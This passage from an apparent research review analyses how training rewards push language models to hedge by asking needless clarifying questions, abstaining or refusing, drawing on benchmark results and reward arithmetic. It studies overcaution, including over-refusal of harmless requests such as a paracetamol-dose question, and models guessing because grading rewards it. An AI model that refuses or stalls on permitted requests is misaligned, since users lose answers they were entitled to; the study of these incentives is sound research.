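Tests of a model trained on conversations without Q-priming give some idea of how it handles clear requests outside the tutoring set-up. Its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.9% on mathematics problems split into pieces, and from 92.0% to 94.1% on the complete versions. If a question counted as a failure on the complete versions, the trained model asked instead of answering in at most 5.9% of cases. Cook and colleagues don't give the same figures for the model with Q-priming, which is more likely to ask too often.

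### Whether reasoning models ask more

Developers commonly train reasoning models with outcome rewards for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If such rewards generally led to over-asking, models might ask more questions in their reasoning mode. RegretBench, the benchmark from *One More Turn, Less Regret*, allows a rough check, because it includes several models with and without reasoning. Each model could ask up to five questions to find out which of several meanings the user had in mind:

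| Model | Turns without reasoning | Turns with reasoning | Correct intent without reasoning | Correct intent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.39 | 1.15 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.16 | 1.06 | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.96 | 1.07 | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| K2-V2 and K2-Think V2 | 0.00 | 4.08 | 39.1% | 74.5% |

Two models asked slightly fewer questions in their reasoning mode, and one asked slightly more. The K2 pair went from almost no questions to about four per conversation. These results show no consistent pattern, and the comparison is weak because a model's two modes may share the same training, while the K2 models are separate models that may differ in other ways.

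RegretBench contains only ambiguous requests, so it can show whether a model asks more questions than it needs, but not whether it asks about clear requests. Accuracy is a poor guide to how many unneeded questions a model asks. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often (79.3% and 79.5%), but GPT-4.1 took 1.20 turns and received a reward of 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout took 2.14 turns and received 0.44.

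The reward also falls with the length of the assistant's text, so it isn't a pure measure of needless questions either. K2-Think V2 had by far the lowest reward, mostly because of how much it wrote. Its deductions averaged 4.58 for text and 0.48 for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking again once the intent is effectively settled. It did ask a lot of questions, but a model that wrote as much and asked only one would still have scored badly.

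### Agents with incomplete instructions

Needless questions matter more for agents, since a question can halt a long task until somebody replies. *LHAW* tests five commercial models, all since succeeded by newer ones, on 285 tasks from which the researchers removed information. The researchers ran agents on the altered tasks and labeled a task outcome-critical if every attempt failed, or benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. During the test, a simulated user could supply the missing details.

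The next table gives the share of attempts in which each agent asked at least one question, for tool use (MCP-Atlas), simulated office work (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). In the last two columns, a language model judged the attempts that included questions:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software repair | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
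| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that erred more often by asking too much than by asking too little. In software repair, its questions raised its success rate over three attempts from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked, and its success rate on the same tasks was 79% whether or not it could ask. But on tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 gained only 0.07 percentage points per question, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for the other models.

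All the tasks lack some information, so the benign ones are the closest to clear requests. In a separate comparison on office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 58% of attempts at benign tasks and 74% of attempts at outcome-critical ones. When its prompt required an explicit plan, it asked more often on the benign tasks (88%) than on the critical ones (77%). There were only 15 benign tasks, so this difference may be due to chance. Still, changing the prompt evidently can affect the ask rate as much as the need for information does.

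*LHAW* also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less when told the user was busy. Across 300 attempts at tool-use tasks, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described an executive who shouldn't be disturbed. The share of completed steps rose by 25.6 percentage points with the first user's help and by 16.7 with the second's. The model could still adjust how much it asked when the prompt described a user who would mind being interrupted more, whatever training had taught it about asking. None of these results shows why the models differ, because *LHAW* compares finished models, not the rewards used to train them.

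### Questions that don't follow uncertainty

A hedging model should ask where it is most likely to be wrong. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, checked whether models do this in a visual game. The model has to pick out which of three coloured grids a person is describing. The colours are very different in the easy rounds and similar in the hard ones. The researchers first sampled five answers to each round without allowing questions and took the most common one. They then repeated the rounds and told the model to ask if it was uncertain.

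The results below cover about 500 rounds. The last column gives the accuracy of the model's original answers in the rounds where it later asked a question:

| Model and rounds | Asked | Original accuracy, all rounds | Original accuracy where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, easy | 6% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, hard | 17% | 87% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, easy | 26% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, hard | 24% | 68% | 70% |

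GPT-5-mini asked more often in hard rounds. Its original answers were right in 71% of the rounds where it asked, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in about a quarter of the rounds regardless of difficulty, and its original answers were just as accurate in those rounds as in the rest. On the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds, however, its original answers were less accurate where it asked (63%) than overall (71%). A smaller Qwen model almost never asked, even though it was right only about half the time.

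The larger Qwen model's questions were also of little use. One of the researchers answered 116 of them and judged only 42% relevant to the task. A typical irrelevant question was "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", which didn't identify what was unclear about the description. After the replies, the model's accuracy on those rounds fell slightly, from 77.6% to 74.1%. Since asking didn't improve its accuracy, the model's needless questions look like poor judgement rather than a way to avoid errors.

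The hard rounds are also more ambiguous, so Ali and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-5-mini asked questions because the description was unclear or because it expected to be wrong. For a user, the difference matters only when a request is clear but hard to answer.

### Separating hedging from misjudgement

The ask rates on clear and ambiguous requests can show whether training made a model better at telling the two apart or just more willing to ask. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a measure for this:

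d′ = z(ask rate on ambiguous requests) − z(ask rate on clear requests)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that asks equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0. If it simply becomes more willing to ask, both rates rise and d′ stays the same.

The measure is 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for the trained model on the Abg-CoQA results from *Reasoning While Asking*. The trained model had a wider gap between its two ask rates than GPT-4o (20 percentage points compared with 11), but by this measure it was no better at recognising ambiguity and was just much more likely to ask. That could be hedging, but it could equally come from imitating examples full of questions.

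To find out whether the reward is responsible, researchers would have to change it and train again. They wouldn't need to try every combination of L and c. If each conversation ends in an answer and includes n questions, its reward is

(1 + L) × 1(correct) − L − cn

Subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. Adding L and then dividing by 1 + L leaves

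1(correct) − [c/(1 + L)] × n

Only the ratio c/(1 + L) matters, so training with L = 1 and c = 0.1 is equivalent to training with L = 3 and c = 0.2. Under GRPO, the two rewards produce identical advantages. Researchers could keep L at 1 and set c to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, so that a question has to add 0.20, 0.05 or 0.01 to the chance of being right. If the model can abstain or stall, L also has its own effect, and they would have to vary it separately.

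A higher ask rate at c = 0.02 wouldn't prove hedging by itself. Suppose a model wrongly sees a 10% chance that a clear request is ambiguous, and expects to guess the right meaning half the time if it is. By its own estimate, a question adds 0.05 to its chance of being right. It will ask when the break-even gain is 0.01 and answer when it is 0.20, even though its mistake is about ambiguity. To tell the two causes apart, researchers also have to look at which clear requests the model asks about, and whether the replies can help:

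| Observation on clear requests | Hedging | Misjudged ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it asks about most | Those it would often get wrong | Those that look like ambiguous ones |
| Effect of a smaller c/(1 + L) | More questions, mainly about hard requests | More questions, mainly about requests that look ambiguous |
| Simulated user replies only that nothing is missing | The model learns to stop asking | The model keeps asking, because it can't tell these requests from ambiguous ones |

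Such an experiment would need clear requests of varying difficulty and a starting model that sometimes asks about them and sometimes answers, so that GRPO can compare the two. It would also need several runs for each reward, since one in five GRPO runs in the shopping game behaved differently from the others.

*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares a reward for the questions themselves with two outcome rewards, one using a fixed program as the simulated user and the other using a language model. Each reward has only one training run, evaluated after 40, 16 and 40 updates respectively, so a difference in ask rates between the two outcome rewards could come from the simulated user, the amount of training or chance.

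## Abstaining and refusing as other ways to avoid error

Instead of asking a clarifying question, a model that has low confidence in its answer can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, or refuse as if the request were unsafe. Both responses avoid the error penalty L but leave the user without an answer. The evidence is more direct for abstention than for hedging by asking, because researchers have trained the same model on rewards that differ only in how they treat "I don't know".

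### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and picks up regular patterns such as spelling, but an arbitrary fact such as a birthday follows no pattern. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge models mainly by tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses when unsure scores higher on these tests than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know", because it gets some of those questions right by luck and loses nothing on the rest.

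A later version of the argument, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example with two OpenAI models. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the correct share minus the wrong share:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
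| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty as small as L = 0.09 would reverse the order.

When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so abstaining on them was the better choice for any L above about 0.1.

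Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score uncertainty. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know", and its scale may still rank such a reply below one with factual errors.

These tests treat a clarifying question like an abstention. In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer to "What does PGGB stand for?" Kalai and colleagues write that a reliable assistant would have said it didn't know or asked for more context, and they count both replies as abstentions. That makes sense in a test that ends after one reply, because a clarifying question goes unanswered and earns 0. So right-or-wrong grading discourages questions in a single-turn test, although it encourages them in clarification training. This may partly explain why the chat models of 2023 and 2024 asked so few questions, along with annotators' apparent preference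 for complete answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty. They express a penalty of L as a threshold t = L/(1 + L), the break-even point from Chow's rule. Their scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, which favours the same actions as deducting L points for an error and giving 0 for an abstention.

To show how grading affects what developers adopt, they tested a simple filter in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the filter lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4's from 0.49 to 0.36. When the prompt stated a penalty of L = 1 and the scoring applied it, the filter raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and Grok 4's from 0.22 to 0.26. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a filter that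 reduces errors.

This is good evidence about the incentives of people who choose between models. It doesn't show that the benchmarks caused the guessing, since the paper doesn't train any model under the two kinds of grading.

### Training with and without credit for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The first reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

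The two-valued reward looks like L = 1, but it is right-or-wrong grading on a different scale. An abstention loses as much as an error, so guessing is never worse. With three values, answering beats abstaining only when p is above 0.5. These are the results on CRAG with retrieved documents to help the models, where the abstention column is whatever remains after correct and wrong answers:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
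|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, prompted only | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 53.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. For Llama, the three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

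The two rewards have different effects because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so the group provides no training signal. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention scores lower than that answer. Since an abstention never scores higher than another response, training gradually removes abstentions. With the three-valued reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, so it gets the highest score in groups where the model never finds the right answer.

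The result also held in another laboratory's set-up. In an early phase of the project described in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared right-or-wrong rewards with rewards that penalised errors, training three other models with each. On a score that penalised errors, every model did better on both test sets when trained with the error penalty, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question.

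Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which comes close to changing the price of a hedge while keeping everything else fixed. If abstaining earns a points, answering is better when 2p − 1 > a, which means when p > (1 + a)/2. The correct shares below follow from the published figures:

| Reward for abstaining | p needed for answering to win | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
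| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The abstention rate moved in the direction the break-even points predict. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure is the correct share minus the wrong share, which is exactly what training with that reward optimizes. For a user who loses three points from an error, the three models would score −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1, so only the model trained with +0.5 would do better than answering "I don't know" to everything.

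On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% of questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that it recognises the limits of its knowledge. But it also missed some answers it could have found. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, Llama with documents got 26.1% right after two-valued training and 15.0% after three-valued training. The three-valued model is still clearly safer, since it answered 15.9% of questions wrongly, compared with 73.7% for the two-valued model.

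How a model learns to abstain also affects which questions it abstains on. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it keeps getting wrong. For their comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none were correct. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, though the original model had got 83.0% of them right. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Imitation taught one model to abstain far outside the subject of its training, while reinforcement learning that let a model earn points for answers did not. Models that learn to ask clarifying questions by imitating examples full of them could plausibly also ask too often outside the subject of their training.

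### Penalties stated in the prompt

A penalty applied in training can change a model's behavior even if the model never reads about it. But for the proposal to state the penalty in the prompt to work, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that with the threshold, and act on the result. In earlier multiple-choice experiments, Wu and colleagues found that models often fail at this, and work from 2026 suggests that the problem is widespread.

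Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain enough. At the two highest thresholds, which correspond to L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below 0 and would have done better by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100, at which point a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. They tested a range of models on graduate-level science questions, GSM8K, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The models kept answering almost everything, and abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

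Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with a rule that compares the stated confidence with the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more on HLE, the rule improved the normalised score of every model in their results. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. They conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but don't use the estimate in their decisions.

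The models were also overconfident on HLE. The average gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, so a model that faithfully followed its own confidence would still have answered too often. Even with the rule, none of the ten models reached a score of 0, so saying "I don't know" every time would have been better.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether the threshold or the wording of the instruction has more effect. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models, saved at different stages of their training, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt below except the one that merely permits "I don't know" set a threshold of 75%:

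| Instruction | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the wording used by Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| The same, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| A plain instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Threshold expressed as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Threshold with "I don't know" named as the alternative, and the points for each reply | 35% |
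| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold, with the reply limited to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points with this format and by 5.5 points without it, although the rate should have risen.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the instruction has changed its estimate of its chance of being right. Without the special format, decisions across five thresholds broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for one version.

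An abstention rate of 91% left little room for an increase. But in four other models where the format produced abstention rates between 38% and 66%, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points. The tests cover short factual questions and open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show that the largest models are equally insensitive to the threshold. Results from Kalai and colleagues suggest that the largest models respond somewhat better.

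Training a model on stated thresholds only partly helped. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 30%, where it should have answered most often. It answered 17% of the questions, compared with 31% at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose. But when the prompt also asked for a short reply, both versions went back to answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

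Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of factual questions from TriviaQA, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong by a strict matching rule. After training with a penalty that followed the stated threshold, it answered 27.6%, and 22.1% of those answers were wrong. But raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2.03 percentage points. The reduction was 2.23 points in a control whose reward always used 75%, regardless of the stated threshold. The difference in overall score between the two versions varied too much from run to run to show which reward is better.

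Terven and colleagues point to one possible reason. For a threshold t, they score a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, and compare each attempt with the others in its group. If all eight attempts are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can therefore learn what the threshold means only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

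The difference between training and prompting matters when testing whether a model asks clarifying questions as a hedge. A model can learn from its rewards to avoid errors and still not respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. If it asks just as often when the prompt states a higher penalty, the training reward may still have caused the questions. If it asks more often, the cause might be the prompt's wording.

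Describing a person may work better than giving a number, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less in *LHAW* when told that the user was busy. But the model and the task differ from those in the abstention tests, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Refusing when answering might do harm

Refusal protects against a different kind of mistake, which is helping someone do harm. If somebody asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous for a small child, they are most likely a worried parent, but the answer could also help someone who wants to hurt a child.

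Let g be the chance that answering does no harm, and M the points that a safety reward deducts for a harmful answer. A harmless, helpful answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. Answering then earns g − (1 − g)M on average, so it is better than refusing when

g > M / (1 + M)

This is the rule for abstaining, with g in place of p and M in place of L. At M = 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure that no harm will follow. If it puts g at 0.85 for the paracetamol question, answering earns −0.50 and refusing earns 0, so it should refuse, even though 85% of the people who send such a request would use the answer harmlessly.

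Whether this is excessive depends on the real harm. If M = 9 matches that harm, refusing prevents more harm than the over-refusals cause. If the designer has set M far above the actual harm, the model refuses even when an answer's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, just as it hedges by asking when L is too high.

A designer can also deduct n points for refusing a harmless request. The condition for answering becomes

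g > M / (1 + n + M)

With M = 9, setting n = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82, and n = 9 lowers it to 0.47. Like a penalty for asking questions, a penalty for needless refusals makes the cautious action less attractive without changing the penalty for a mistake.

That penalty is the wrong remedy if the model misjudges g. The model might put g at 0.85 because the request contains the words "dangerous" and "child", even though 999 in 1,000 people who ask about the dose are harmless. Better examples of harmless requests that sound alarming would correct the estimate. Raising n would make the model answer this request, but it would also make it answer others where 0.85 is accurate.

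Asking users about their purpose is of limited use because someone who wants to do harm can claim to be a parent. That reply reads the same as an honest one, so the question leaves g almost unchanged. In training with a simulated user who always tells the truth, the question would appear to establish the user's purpose, and the model could learn to rely on replies that are weak evidence outside training.

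Another remedy is to grade the safety of what the model writes instead of whether it refuses. A grader that classifies replies only as answers or refusals has no suitable category for one that says any suspected overdose needs urgent medical help and explains how to get it, but gives no quantities. Suppose this reply is worth 0.6 to a harmless user and does 0.2 points of harm with a malicious one. At g = 0.85, it scores 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48, compared with 0 for refusing and −0.50 for the full answer. A reward based on the output would therefore steer the model away from refusing even at M = 9.

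The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the change gives the model a safe action that is also useful, so the trainer doesn't have to choose between more harmful answers and more refusals. The weak point is the grader, which now has to score text for both usefulness and harm. If it scores cautious replies too highly, the model can learn to hedge in another way, by giving a vague reply to every request that sounds sensitive.

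### How the three hedges differ

Asking, abstaining and refusing suit different kinds of uncertainty, and only asking brings in anything new:

| | Asking | Abstaining | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty it suits | What the user wants | Whether the model knows the answer | Whether an answer would do harm |
| Information it brings in | The user's reply | None | None |
| How the user can recover | Reply, then wait for the answer | Look elsewhere | Rephrase, explain the purpose or look elsewhere |
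| Who pays if it is needless | The user, in time and effort | The user, who misses an answer the model could have given | The user, who also learns that the request looked improper |
| How a grader can detect a needless one | Compare the answers with and without a reply | Make the model answer, then check | Test it on requests known to be harmless |

The PGGB question shows why the choice of hedge matters. People who ask about an acronym have usually seen it somewhere, and may be able to say whether it came from a film magazine or a biology paper. A clarifying question could therefore lead to the right expansion, while "I don't know" would not. Abstaining is better when the user asks for a stranger's birthday. The user can't supply the missing fact, so q is no higher than p and a clarifying question only delays the admission that the model doesn't know.

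Needless questions are harder to spot than needless abstentions or refusals because a question can raise the chance of being right. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 clear requests right by answering at once. It is unsure about 30 of the 100 and would get 15 of those right. If it abstains on those 30 or refuses them, it ends up with 65 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 30 blanks, and anyone who looks at its record can see the blanks.

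Suppose the model asks clarifying questions about the 30 instead, and hints from the simulated user let it get 24 of them right. It then has 89 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no blanks. This record looks better than that of a model that answers everything, and useful questions about ambiguous requests would produce the same record. A developer who monitors accuracy would notice if the model began to abstain more often, but might reward it for asking more questions.

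A grader can check an abstention by making the model answer. Moon reports such a check for the final version of OLMo 3 7B. When the model could reply only with an answer or "I abstain", its decisions on 483 of 500 questions were consistent with a belief that it had less than an even chance of being right. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those right. A correct forced answer may be a lucky guess, so it doesn't prove that the abstention was needless, but sampling several answers gives a fair estimate of p.

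Checking a question is more complicated because it depends on the difference between p and q. The grader has to run the conversation twice, with and without a reply, and then decide whether any improvement came from information a real user would have had. If the request is clear, having a simulated user reply only that nothing is missing would separate the benefit of an extra turn from the benefit of a hint.

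Refusals fall between the two. The grader can recognise most of them from their wording, but people may disagree about whether one was needless, because that depends on a judgement about harm. Making the model answer only partly helps to settle this, since the same text may be harmless for one reader and dangerous for another.

The hedges can also overlap. In GRIL, the reply "insufficient information" works as a question only because the program supplies the missing number. A refusal can hide a lack of knowledge, as when a model declines to discuss a medicine it knows little about. An evaluator who counts only one kind of reply may miss part of the hedging.

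### Closing one exit

If a model asks fewer questions after a trainer raises their price, it may have started to answer more. It may also have started to abstain. The expected rewards show how this could happen. Take a request with p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, and let L = 1:

| Question cost c | Reward for abstaining | Answer now | Ask, then answer | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
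| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1 | Ask |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | Answer |

Raising the penalty for a question, c, from 0.1 to 0.5 stops the questions, but the model switches to "I don't know" and the user still gets no answer. If the trainer then counts abstentions as errors, the model goes back to asking questions, even with c at 0.5. It answers immediately only when asking and abstaining are both penalized more than a guess would be on average, and those immediate answers are wrong 60% of the time.

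The best of these outcomes depends on the user. A user who could easily have answered a clarifying question is worse off when the model abstains. If the answer would not have helped, so that q = p = 0.4, abstaining was the best action from the start, and penalizing it only makes the model guess instead.

A model can also avoid error by refusing to answer. Suppose the reward scores "I don't know" as an error, while a separate safety judge gives any refusal at least 0. A model that is unlikely to be correct (low p) then gets more reward by refusing a hard question as unsafe. Designers can prevent this by scoring a refusal of a clearly harmless request the same as an abstention.

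*TruthRL* gives evidence that a model stops abstaining when training doesn't reward it, though the model's only alternative was to answer. Without retrieved documents, the Qwen model abstained on 21.3% of CRAG questions before training with the two-valued reward and 0.2% after. Correct answers rose by 4.7 percentage points and wrong ones by 16.4, so most of the lost abstentions appear to have become errors, although the figures compare totals and don't follow individual questions.

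That experiment can't show whether the model would have asked questions instead, because it had nobody to ask. The tests by Moon, by Wang and colleagues and by Terven and colleagues have the same limitation, since they only offer a choice between answering and abstaining. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, the model can ask or answer but gets no reward for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues put questions and abstentions in the same category, so their results can't separate the two. None of these experiments changes the reward for one hedge while keeping the others available.

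An experiment on substitution would give a model all three actions on the same mix of ambiguous requests, clear but hard requests, and clear and easy ones. The trainer would raise c while keeping the reward for abstaining fixed, and separately lower that reward while keeping c fixed. Based on the break-even points, raising c should move the model towards abstaining on the hard requests, where replies add little, and lowering the reward for abstaining should move it towards asking wherever a reply might help. If the simulated user leaks answers, lowering the reward for abstaining should also lead the model to ask more questions about clear requests.

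The instructions would need as much care as the rewards. Moon found that limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" affected abstention far more than the threshold did. If the prompt mentions abstaining but not asking, the model may prefer abstaining for that reason alone. A fair test would give the three actions equal prominence in the prompt and repeat the comparison with different wording to see whether the shift between hedges persists.

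## Charging for questions

Deducting enough points for each question will make a model ask less often, but it removes the reason to hedge only if the reward never favours a question when the user would rather have an answer. By the break-even formula, c / (1 + L) must be at least as large as the same ratio calculated from how much questions and errors actually burden the user. If it is larger, the model guesses too much, so the deduction has to make the two ratios equal. Researchers have tried fixing the deduction in advance, raising it with each question, stating it in the prompt, and letting a budget determine it.

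### One price for every question

The usual reward subtracts the same amount for every question or turn. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), for instance, the reward is a score for how much of the expected answer a conversation covers, minus a fixed amount per turn.

A designer who worries about both mistakes and questions may raise the two deductions together. This can leave the decision to ask exactly as it was:

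| L | c | Gain in accuracy needed for asking to beat answering | p needed for answering to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A model loses five times as many points for asking a question in the last row as in the first, yet if it can't abstain, it should ask about the same requests in both. If it can abstain, the higher penalties push it towards "I don't know".

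Even a well-chosen ratio fits only one kind of error. Suppose a question costs the user 0.2 points, a bad film recommendation costs 1 point and a wrong flight booking costs 9. The user then wants a question about a film if it adds more than 0.10 to the chance of being right, and a question about a flight if it adds more than 0.02. With L = 1 for both in the training reward, no value of c gives both results:

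| c | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Matches the user | Guesses when a question would add 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 0.10 | Hedges when a question would add 0.05 to 0.10 | Guesses when a question would add 0.02 to 0.05 |
| 0.04 | Hedges when a question would add 0.02 to 0.10 | Matches the user |

The designer can fix this by varying L. With L = 1 for films and L = 9 for flights, a single c of 0.2 gives the right threshold for each.

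*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that accounts for varying stakes. Before asking each question, the model estimates how much the reply would improve its final choice. Naming an animal correctly is worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly is worth 10. If each question deducts 0.1 points, it must raise the chance of being right by 10 percentage points to be worth asking about the animal, but by only 1 about the disease. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. It involves no training, so the result supports weighing the stakes when deciding whether to ask, but is weaker evidence about how to build a reward.

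If the penalty for each question is too high, the model goes back to guessing. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how this can happen when training compares attempts within a group, though its small models lose reward for consulting other models rather than users. Suppose L = 0 and a group contains two correct guesses, one wrong guess, and one correct answer after two questions. At c = 0.05, the attempt with questions scores 0.90, above the group's average of 0.725, so training reinforces it. At c = 0.20, it scores 0.60, below the average of 0.65, so training discourages it even though it reached the right answer. The reward does favour guessing here, since a guess that is right two thirds of the time earns 0.67 on average.

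A designer may not be able to tune c very finely, because GRPO's scaling cancels the size of a small deduction when every attempt in a group is correct.

### A price that rises with each question

*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) trains models to correct health misinformation in conversations with simulated social media users, who differ in how well they understand health information and how firmly they hold the false belief. At each turn, the model either asks about the user's concerns or gives its correction. The reward compares the quality of a correction given now with the quality it could reach after a question, and subtracts c × n for asking, where n is the number of questions asked so far.

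This penalty is lowest for the first question, which is the one a hedging model is most likely to ask. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether n includes the current question. If n excludes it, the first question has no penalty, the second loses c and the third loses 2c. Three questions then lose 3c in total, the same as with a fixed penalty of c per question, but a single needless question about a clear request loses nothing. A rising penalty can therefore discourage stalling and long interrogations while leaving the incentive to ask one hedging question intact.

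Song and colleagues tested several values of c with Llama 3.1 8B:

| c | Turns | Quality of the correction (0 to 1) | Responses with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 6% |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 9% |

Conversations were longest and corrections were worst when asking questions carried no penalty. The untrained model scored 0.57 when it gave its correction without asking anything, so the extra questions weren't improving the results.

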